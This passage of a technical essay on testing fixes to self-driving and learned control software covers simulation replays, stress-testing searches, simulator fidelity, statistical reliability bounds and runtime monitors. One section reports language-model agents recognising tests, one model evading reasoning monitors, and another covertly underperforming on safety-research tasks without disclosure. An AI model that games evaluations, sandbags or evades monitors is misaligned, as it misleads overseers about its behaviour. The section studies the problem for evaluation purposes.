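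The opposite error is also possible. If another driver swerved to avoid the original car, the recording repeats the swerve, and the fixed car gets room that a real driver might not give it.

Simulated agents, programs that control the other road users and react to the car, remove both errors but add assumptions. If the driver behind brakes as hard as the car with the fixed model but starts one second later, the two cars stop 5 metres apart. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds they just touch, and with two seconds they collide. Whether the fix passes the test therefore depends on the reaction time chosen for the simulated driver.

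The simulator must also supply new sensor input along the changed path. One method rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images. Waymo (2026) reports that rebuilt scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original drive, because the car would now see things the sensors never recorded. The company has developed a world model, a network that generates the camera and laser data that would follow each action. It can fill the gaps, but only with guesses. For example, if a parked lorry hid part of the pavement during the original drive, the recording doesn't show whether a child was standing there.

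### Varying the failure

Changing the speeds, positions, timings and appearance of the recorded case shows whether the fix works beyond that case. Cruise's bus crash happened because the car wrongly predicted that the rear of an articulated bus would follow the front section, which the car could no longer see. Cruise reported that, in extensive simulation, similar crashes were extremely unlikely "even under very similar conditions".

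Because these crashes are rare, a later pass is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the old software crashes in one of every 1,000 variants, it would still get through 1,000 random variants without a crash about 37% of the time. A better test runs the old software first, collects the variants in which it crashes, and runs the new version on those. Passing them shows that the fix works beyond the recorded case, at least for the quantities the developer varied.

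Appearance is harder to vary than speed because a change of light or weather alters every pixel. Waymo's world model can show the same street at night, in fog or in snow when given a written instruction. The driving network might still respond differently to real fog.

Random variation works badly for finding failures that require several conditions at once. Suppose a crash happens only if each of six independent variables, such as the two speeds, the two positions, the timing and the light, lies in a particular tenth of its range. Crashes then fill 0.1⁶, or one millionth, of the space, and 1,000 random runs have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% requires about three million runs. At 30 seconds each, which is typical of a detailed simulator, these runs would take one computer nearly three years. With 1,000 computers they would take about a day, but each additional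 variable of this kind multiplies the work by ten.

### Rerunning older cases

A regression suite is a stored set of cases that the software should still handle after a change, usually including past failures that the developer has fixed. It would catch the overcorrected controller from the cubic loop, which no longer settled from starts near zero, if it included such a start.

Random testing easily catches widespread damage from a fix. After fine-tuning, the ACAS Xu network got about 12% of its previously correct answers wrong, and rechecking a random 20 of the previously correct answers would have revealed the damage about 92% of the time. But if a fix causes errors in only one case in 100,000, a suite of 1,000 random cases will catch the damage about 1% of the time.

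Total scores can hide regressions. If the old and new versions each fail 40 of 1,000 cases, the score stays the same, yet 25 of the new version's failures may be cases that the old one passed. To find these regressions, developers need to compare the two versions case by case.

A test suite also becomes less informative as developers use it to guide their changes, because the software gets fitted to its cases. The training method of Curcio and colleagues deals with this by drawing new cases for every test. When the controller fails a case, the method adds that case to the training set, retrains the controller, and restarts the statistical test from scratch. The guarantee applies only to the final controller, which passes the new test. By the same logic, test results from before a fix do not apply to the fixed software.

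### Searching for new failures

Falsification uses the result of each run to choose the next one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested Autoware Mini, driving software that also runs on a research car at the University of Tartu. In one scenario a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and the search can vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. It works like this:

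1. The program draws 20 cases, spread over the permitted ranges.
2. It runs each case and scores how close the car came to a dangerous collision.
3. It favours the most dangerous cases, combines their settings in pairs and makes small random changes.
4. It runs the new cases, keeps the most dangerous ones and repeats until time runs out.

In a detailed simulator, a three-hour search ran 360 cases on average and found 76 in which the moving car came within a metre of the pedestrian. Because a directed search concentrates on likely failures, these figures do not give the failure rate on the road.

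Adaptive stress testing goes further and chooses disturbances throughout the run. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial driving system for trucks. A car cuts in front of the truck, and a second network, the adversary, adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives that car. The adversary learns as follows:

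1. A noise model states how likely each error is. Errors average zero, and their typical size along the road grows from 1 metre at close range to 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.
2. At each step the adversary picks an error and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, so unlikely errors cost more.
3. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. A collision carries no penalty.
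4. Over many runs, the adversary learns to cause collisions with errors that are as likely as possible.

Random errors from the same noise model caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the adversary caused a collision every time.

Most of these crashes followed a similar pattern, which required a long series of errors that shifted the car's perceived position to the left. Such a series is extremely unlikely under the noise model, in which each error is independent of the last. But a misaligned sensor could easily produce one, so this kind of crash may be more likely on a real truck than under the noise model.

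The study also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generator of whole error sequences. It keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on them and repeats. This caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random ones. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the truck's planning software.

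Replaying the error sequences that caused these crashes is a useful check after a fix, but the adversary should also train again, this time against the fixed software. It learned the weaknesses of the old version, and the new one may have different weaknesses.

The failures also have to be plausible. A search that controls a pedestrian can always make her jump in front of the car at the last moment, and no fix could prevent that collision. To avoid such cases, *Dynasto* (2026) looks for failures that are behaviourally plausible as well as varied. It combines learned hostile road users with an evolutionary search over starting conditions.

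A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none, because a search with different settings, more time or another simulator might find some. In preliminary trials by Warner and colleagues, the adversary caused a collision in 96% of runs at the default learning rate, which controls how strongly each result changes the adversary's network. The figure fell to 3% when the rate was about three times higher, and also when it was six times lower, although the truck and the scenario were the same. A tester who had started with a poor setting could easily have concluded that the truck was much safer than it was.

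Running the same search on the old software tests whether the search can find the original failure. If it does so within the time limit, and finds nothing after the fix, the fault has either gone or become harder to find. This check is less useful for failures without warning signs, because the evolutionary search uses near misses to find crashes. If a car drives normally until one particular obstruction makes it misread the scene, as with Cruise's bus, there may be few near misses to follow, and the search may do little better than random testing.

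### How far the simulator can be trusted

Every step so far relies on the simulator. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. Both occurred in the earlier model-car study, which compared a modular system, which locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path, with an end-to-end network that steers directly from camera images. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

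| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, different room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

There were few runs, but the simulator's errors were large, and it both underestimated and overestimated performance. A developer relying on the simulator would have rejected the end-to-end network for the room where it worked and approved it for the room where it failed every time. On an easier course, both systems passed every run in every setting, so a comparison there would have made the simulator look perfect.

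The researchers traced the modular system's failures to its perception. When they gave it the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation. The simulated depth sensor had produced cleaner data than the real one. The old version of the system already passes in this simulator, so passing a replay there would not show that a fix to its obstacle detection had worked.

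The simulator also modelled vehicle physics inaccurately. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. Its left turns were 45% too tight but its right turns only 14% too tight, perhaps because the developers had calibrated it on right turns.

A simulation's result can depend on the simulator's time step. Prebet and colleagues found 181 crashes in their original traffic that braking did not prevent, although according to their proof it should have. The simulator moves the cars in short jumps instead of continuously, and whether a crash occurred depended on the length of the jump.

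#### Comparing one simulator with another

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for a second driving system, FrenetiX. But a failure occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so nearly all the matching results were safe drives. In a scenario where another car cuts in, searches in the simple simulator averaged about 600 tests each and found no failure that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator averaged 129 failures in 320 tests.

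The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only there. This method found about twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. Still, 20% of a sample of pedestrian cases that had passed in the simple simulator failed when rerun in the detailed one.

The detailed simulator only stands in for reality here. According to the 2026 review, agreement between simulators does not show that their results match physical outcomes, and repeating runs reduces random variation but not errors in the model.

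#### Learned world models

World models raise the same issue in a new form, because their physics and their images both come from training data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests the images, and reports that a driving network planned almost the same path from simulated versions of real camera frames as from the originals. The end points four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames.

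This is good agreement for single decisions, but a drive contains many. The network replans every 0.53 seconds, so it makes about 38 decisions in a 20-second run. If disagreements occurred at random, about a third of such runs would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in difficult moments, which are the moments a replay is meant to test.

Other comparisons cover whole drives or tasks. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of a driving network ranked the same in its simulator as in tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because the two scores run in opposite directions. With only six versions, a correlation of magnitude 0.84 is compatible with a true magnitude from about 0.1 to 0.98.

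*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares robots on four handling tasks, with 20 starting arrangements each, and also finds that simulated scores correlate strongly with real ones, though the simulated scores were slightly higher. The starting arrangements came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data, so the result provides little evidence about unusual situations, where a developer most needs to test a fix.

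A world model can track the general trend in success rates and still rank the wrong version of a network highest. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models with a conventional robot simulator, using eight control networks and 300 starts for each. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. The other model's results had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's, but it underrated the three best networks. They succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in the conventional simulator, but only about 67%, 69% and 67% in the world model, which placed the best network last of the three by a small margin. A targeted fix often changes the overall success rate by less than either model's average error, so such a test may not show whether the new version is better.

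Testing a fix in the same world model used to train it can also hide failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that driving networks can learn to exploit errors in a learned simulator, choosing actions that look ideal there but fail in reality. A replay in that simulator would still score those actions highly. Testing in a separately built simulator, or on a track, would be more likely to expose the failures.

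### When the model recognises the test

Simulated tests of language models have a problem that more accurate physics cannot solve. A model that works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, may detect signs that its surroundings are artificial, such as an invented company name or a folder that contains only the files the test needs. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its score measures only its behaviour in tests.

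Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. The developer then trains it on test-like examples, and it learns to recognise 90% of the tests. The measured rate falls to 1% and the model passes when the original failure is replayed, but its behaviour in service has not changed.

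OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, according to its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Part of its improvement in simulated workplace tasks could therefore come from detecting the simulation.

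OpenAI has also measured how much a model's work can depend on what the task appears to be for. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks framed as research into making models more capable. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A test that used only one framing could not have revealed the gap.

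Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. But once the changed model's reply differs from the recorded one, the user's next recorded message no longer fits, and another model has to write the user's messages. If those messages don't read like a real person's, they may reveal that it is a test.

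## How much a run of passed tests proves

If the fixed software passes every simulated test, we can easily calculate from the number of tests an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. That limit holds only under certain conditions, and a targeted fix violates several of them.

Let p be the probability that the software fails in one encounter, drawn at random from those it meets in service. It passes one such test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, the tester rules out every p that would have given this result less than a 5% chance. The largest p left satisfies

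(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand passes with no failures support, at 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 0.3%. One failure among the thousand raises the bound to about 0.47%. At 99% confidence with no failures, the bound is about 4.6/n, where n is the number of tests, so supporting the claim by Curcio and colleagues that at most 1% of runs break a safety limit requires 459 passes.

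*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The probability that the software meets the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The same formula gives the probability that a run of tests will miss a rare fault. A fault that causes a failure in one in 10,000 encounters goes undetected in 1,000 tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

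### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly requires a critical system to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim that a system meets it takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in real time would need about 340 years.

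In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical shortcut avoids this. One shortcut they examined is the reliability growth model, which uses the whole history of failures and fixes to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. They applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after one bug fix to 0.0008 after six. In the fitted model, each fix divides the failure probability by about four. At that rate, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight with ten inputs a second, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

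Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In tests of a command and control system, total test time grew twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because each fix is as likely to do harm as good.

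Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two instead fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program, which failed together far more often than independence predicts. Driving networks trained on the same recordings could easily share weaknesses too.

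Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by another route. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for s more hours is

t / (t + s).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first run a billion hours without failure in testing. Someone who already had strong grounds for confidence needs less testing, but then most of their final confidence comes from those grounds rather than the test.

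Simulation can overcome the limit on testing time for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected wait for a failure at the one-in-a-billion level falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Driving software gets new inputs many times a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

### What the count takes for granted

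The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and have the same mix of situations as real use, that the software doesn't change, and that the simulator reproduces whatever would make the software fail.

The mix of test conditions matters even when every test is realistic. Software that fails in 2% of foggy encounters and never in clear weather would have an 82% chance of passing all 1,000 tests if 1% of them had fog. If 20% of encounters in service had fog, it would fail in 0.4% of all encounters, which is above the 0.3% failure rate that the passes seemed to support.

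Tests that resemble each other are not independent. A developer might make 20 variants of each of 50 recorded scenes and count 1,000 tests. If all the variants of a scene pass or fail together, the developer has only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6%.

Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters, the probability of failure and the probability that a failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run, so passes after the first add no evidence.

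They also asked what happens if an assessor only suspects that the test results depend on each other. They gave a 5% probability to results that cluster together and 5% to results that tend to alternate, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with these doubts. As passes accumulated, this confidence at first grew almost as fast as it would for independent tests. Then it peaked and fell towards zero, because a very long run of passes can also mean that the tests are all alike. This worst case is probably too pessimistic for most test programmes, but it suggests that a developer with a million passes should spend the next month checking how much the tests differ rather than running another million.

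Doubts about the simulator set a similar limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether a run has passed. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out a fault's trigger, software with that fault has at least a 5% chance of passing every run, however many there are.

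### What a fix does to the count

The replayed failure does not count toward n, because the developer changed the software until it passed. Neither does any other case that guided the change.

Fresh random tests solve this problem, but repeated attempts create another. Suppose a developer keeps changing the software and running 1,000 new tests until a version passes them all. If every version fails in 0.3% of encounters, each has about a 5% chance of passing. Over 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Curcio and colleagues restart their test after every change, but fresh draws alone don't remove this effect. The tester also has to set a stricter standard for each attempt. To keep the overall risk at 5% over 20 attempts, each can have a risk of 0.25%, and the bound becomes 6/n. This only doubles the number of tests needed.

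Tests passed by the old version are harder to use as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. They see only one way to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault, which is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict, because small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability.

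Some results from before the fix carry over exactly. If the fixed software chooses the same action at every step when given the recorded inputs of an old drive, the drive would have gone the same way. This check is most useful for real drives, which nobody can rerun. It works well for narrow changes, such as a patch to one linear piece of a network, and badly for fine-tuning, which usually shifts nearly every output a little. Any drive in which the fix changes an action needs a new test.

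### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

A developer who can't show that behaviour is identical may still have good reason to think the fix helped. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out how much this belief should count in assessing reliability. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors can justify a whole distribution, so in conservative Bayesian inference they make only a few statements about it and, of all the priors consistent with those statements, use the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

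In one example the assessor makes two statements:

- There is a 99% chance that the old version's failure probability is at most 0.001.
- There is a 90% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new version is 0.11. It falls to 0.0051 after 10 passes and 0.00104 after 1,000, but no number of passes brings it below 0.001. This is because the statements allow both versions to have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and the worst-case prior includes that case.

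Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious belief that a bug fix is an improvement, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Their formula then gives a bound of 0.51 before testing and about 0.0013 after 1,000 passes. If that belief is no larger than the doubt about the old version (1% here), the new version always fails in the worst case, and the method gives no useful bound.

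An assessor who knows more about the old version can get a figure below 0.001. The next table assumes a full distribution for the old version's failure probability, with an average of about 0.001. The last column shows ordinary Bayesian updating with that distribution as the prior for the new version.

| Passes by the new version | 90% belief in improvement | 99% belief | Old distribution as prior |
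|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 538 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 261 | 160 | 91 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 39 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 105 | 10 | 0 |

*Expected failures per million demands*

The floor in the last row comes from doubt about whether the new version is an improvement. The worst case places all of that doubt where the old version is at its best, so the new version gets no credit for matching or beating a very good old one. With 50% belief in the improvement, the floor would be 693 per million, not much better than the old version's average of 999.

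The last column treats the new version as merely equal to the old. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is too optimistic, even for an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse. Passed tests quickly rule out a version that fails very often, but one that fails somewhat less often can pass the same tests and keep the expected failure rate up. The assessor's certainty does not exclude such a version.

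The floor disappears if the assessor can also claim the old version may have been perfect. If the assessor adds a 50% chance of perfection to the two statements above, 10,000 passes lower the expected rate to 37 per million. But a developer who has just fixed a crash can't make this claim, because the old version failed.

The method can also be too cautious. After 100,000 passes, the 3/n rule gives a 95% bound of 30 per million, while the worst-case expected value with 90% belief is 135 per million. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the assessor may do better to ignore the old version once the new one has a long record of its own.

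### When more old evidence makes things worse

Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended this approach to records of both versions and discuss bug fixes as one application. In their self-driving car example, the goal is 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate for human drivers. The assessor starts 90% confident that the car meets a design target 100 times stricter.

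Without an older version, the car needs to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatal crash. The starting belief that it is good enough is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore has to cut the odds of the bad case, a car right at the limit, by a little more than half. The 3/n rule would require 300 million miles, so the 90% starting belief cuts the required mileage by about three-quarters.

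Now add an older version with its own clean record. The assessor is 90% confident that each version meets the design goal and 95% confident that the new one is no worse than the old. Salako and colleagues' formula gives these requirements:

| Old version's miles without a fatal crash | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
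| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

Evidence from the old version strengthens the case for the new one up to about 460 million miles, and weakens it beyond that. An extremely long clean record implies that the old version was extraordinarily good, which makes it harder for the new one to be no worse. Nothing the assessor has stated rules out that the 5% doubt applies to exactly this case. An engineer might reasonably believe that a small fix to a superb system rarely produces a poor one, but would have to state that belief and defend it with data on past fixes, because the 95% figure doesn't include it.

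These requirements also assume that the old version never failed. A fix normally follows a failure, which the developer would have to include in the calculation, so the old record would be weaker evidence of safety.

Records of similar products help less than a product's own record. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, considered three earlier products that had each handled 10 million demands without failure. With little prior knowledge, those records gave a new product about a 75% chance of doing the same. The new product's own record of 10 million demands without failure, taken alone, gave a 96% chance, and both kinds of evidence together gave 99%.

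### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, then corrects for this when counting failures. If a situation has probability f on the road and q in the test, each failure in it counts as f/q of a failure. Dividing the total by the number of runs gives an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

In the earlier example, a crash happens only when each of six variables lies in a particular tenth of its range, which is one case in a million. A tester who suspects those tenths can draw each variable from its suspected tenth half the time. On average, one run in 64 then crashes, and each crash counts as (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, of a crash. A thousand runs produce about 16 crashes and an estimate near one in a million, with a typical error of 25%. Ordinary random testing would need about 16 million runs for the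 same precision.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the software also crashes when four of the variables lie in certain other tenths, which happens in one case in 10,000. The test now draws those tenths less often than they occur on the road, so 1,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including such a crash. The tester would probably report one failure per million when the true figure is about 100 per million, and the small calculated error would make the report look reliable.

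A fix makes this mistake more likely, because the developer concentrates the test where the old version failed, which is where the new version has just improved. Drawing half the runs from the ordinary mix limits the problem, because those runs are as likely to catch failures elsewhere as an ordinary test of half the size. The weights are also correct only if the road probabilities are correct. If each of the six dangerous tenths is really twice as common as the tester thinks, the crash rate is 64 times the estimate.

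### Scenario and conformal bounds

Scenario methods bound the chance that a controller designed from random cases will fail a new one. For some simple design problems, the bound can rest on the same cases used in the design. The problem has to be convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. With d adjustable numbers and N random cases, the chance of failing the next case is at most d/(N + 1) on average. For example, four adjustable numbers and 999 cases give a bound of 0.4%. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and even if it were, the formula would give no useful bound for a network with a million adjustable numbers and fewer than a million cases.

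Curcio and colleagues therefore train on one set of scenarios and test on new ones. Their 2026 bound covers both safety and performance, allowing at most 1% of runs to break a limit or score below a stated minimum. The tested scenarios did not include the fan's wind, so the bound did not apply to it, although the controllers did handle it.

Conformal methods rank results and don't need a formula for how they vary. A tester might record the smallest gap between the car and any pedestrian in each of 999 runs. If the next run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. So if the smallest gap so far was 0.8 metres, the tester can use that as a lower limit, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that the next run's gap is smaller.

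The conformal bound of one in 1,000 is a weaker claim than the 0.3% from the 3/n rule, even though the number is smaller. It is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have drawn, and some of those sets give a limit that later runs break more often than one time in 1,000. The 3/n bound includes a margin for the chance of drawing such a set. Conformal bounds also need new runs after a fix, because the changed software drives differently and the old gaps no longer come from the same source as the new ones.

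The bound from either method covers untested cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the tests.

### Are moderate targets enough?

Many decisions don't require a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli class rates between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million hours as moderate. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that a calculation is useful even when it reveals weak grounds for confidence. According to Salako and Zhao, the software-based protection system at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands. A run of about 4,600 passed tests supports that target at 99% confidence.

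Testing against moderate targets can also separate good controllers from bad ones. Curcio and colleagues trained four controllers for each machine with standard learning methods. The controllers' average training scores levelled off at similar values, but in random tests from the smaller, standard region they differed in how often they broke a safety limit. The rates ranged from 2.6% to 13.7% of runs on the cart and from 5.3% to 47.6% on the drone.

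Testing a driving system against a target of one failure in 10,000 encounters takes 30,000 fresh runs. At 30 seconds each, the runs take 250 hours on one computer, so a developer could do them after every fix. That failure rate is a reasonable target for unnecessary hard braking, but not for deaths.

Salako and colleagues put the 2013 American road fatality rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate takes about 275 million simulated miles without a fatal crash. At 30 mph, 10,000 computers running in real time could cover that distance in 38 days. A large company could therefore simulate that many miles.

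The mix of situations is harder to get right. Cruise estimated that a failure in its old collision software would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a company builds its simulated traffic from 20 million miles of recordings, the chance that they contain no event that rare is between 14% and 82%. If they contain none, a simulator that reproduces only the kinds of situation in those recordings could run all 275 million miles without testing the situation that causes the failure.

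## Enclosing a large model in limits that can be proved

A developer who can't prove a large network safe can still limit its actions by putting a small component, called a runtime monitor, between the network and the machine it controls. The monitor checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the replacement actions, so it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

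The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which was designed from the start with software changes in mind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that never adopted a better process because the previous change to its control code had shut down production. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, they explain, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, while upgrading the majority means that a bug in the new version brings the system down.

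Sha illustrates the alternative with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a developer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. The fast program runs first, but it can only reorder the items, not add, delete or alter them. A short program, also proved correct, then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

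### How Simplex works

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. This requires a backup controller that is simple enough to have a proved safe zone. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call this zone the recoverable region. At each step:

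1. The untrusted controller, which can be a network of any size, proposes an action.
2. The monitor computes all the states that this action could lead to by the next decision.
3. If they all lie in the recoverable region, the machine carries out the action.
4. If any of them lies outside, the backup acts instead.

A machine that starts in the region therefore stays there. Every permitted action ends inside it, and so does every action of the backup.

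Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex and gives the best performance, while its backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process used in making computer chips, so that engineers could upgrade the controller while it was running.

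### When the monitor must act

For example, a car might be travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup system brakes at 5 m/s², starting half a second after the monitor triggers the switch. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor must trigger the switch before the clear distance falls below that.

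If it switches at 45 metres, only 35 remain when braking begins, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 350), or about 7 m/s. If the engineer forgot the delay and set the switch at 40 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. In both cases the monitor detects a real danger and the backup brakes as designed, but the car has already left the recoverable region.

The threshold must also allow for the time between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The monitor must already switch at a reading of 51 metres, because the next would be 49.

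### Proving an envelope of permitted actions

Instead of proving one backup and one switching rule, an engineer can prove an envelope, which states all the actions that are permitted in each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use such envelopes to verify networks. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving things about programs that control continuously moving machines. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

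1. Prove that the machine stays safe for unlimited time if every action lies within the envelope.
2. Derive from that proof a formula that says whether a given action is permitted in a given state.
3. Use a network verifier to show that the network's action satisfies the formula at every state in the safe zone.

Prebet and colleagues give the example of a car at distance p from a wall. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, with negative values towards the wall, and may have to wait up to T seconds before it can choose again. The car stays clear of the wall if p + Tv is always positive. If T is 0.5, a controller that sets v = −p meets this condition at every distance because p − 0.5p is positive, but one that sets v = −3p fails it at every distance because p − 1.5p is negative.

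The proof in step 1 already covers the motion, so the verifier examines only one decision at a time and its errors don't build up. But someone has to find and prove the envelope first, and the resulting formulas usually contain squares and products, which standard network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that breaks such formulas into simpler questions for an existing verifier.

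Their main test used eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with six layers of 45 neurons. They took the envelope from an earlier proof about aircraft collision avoidance. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the networks are safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of dangerous advice. In one case the network advises a climbing pilot to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft come dangerously close. Even the two safe networks gave dangerous advice when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

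For a car following another at constant speed, the program took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list all its failures. A network that steered an airship in changing wind performed very well on average, but unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its range.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified this way had 270 neurons, so step 3 isn't feasible for a large driving model. But the formula from step 2 doesn't depend on the network's size, and a monitor can use it to check each action as the car drives.

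### The highway study

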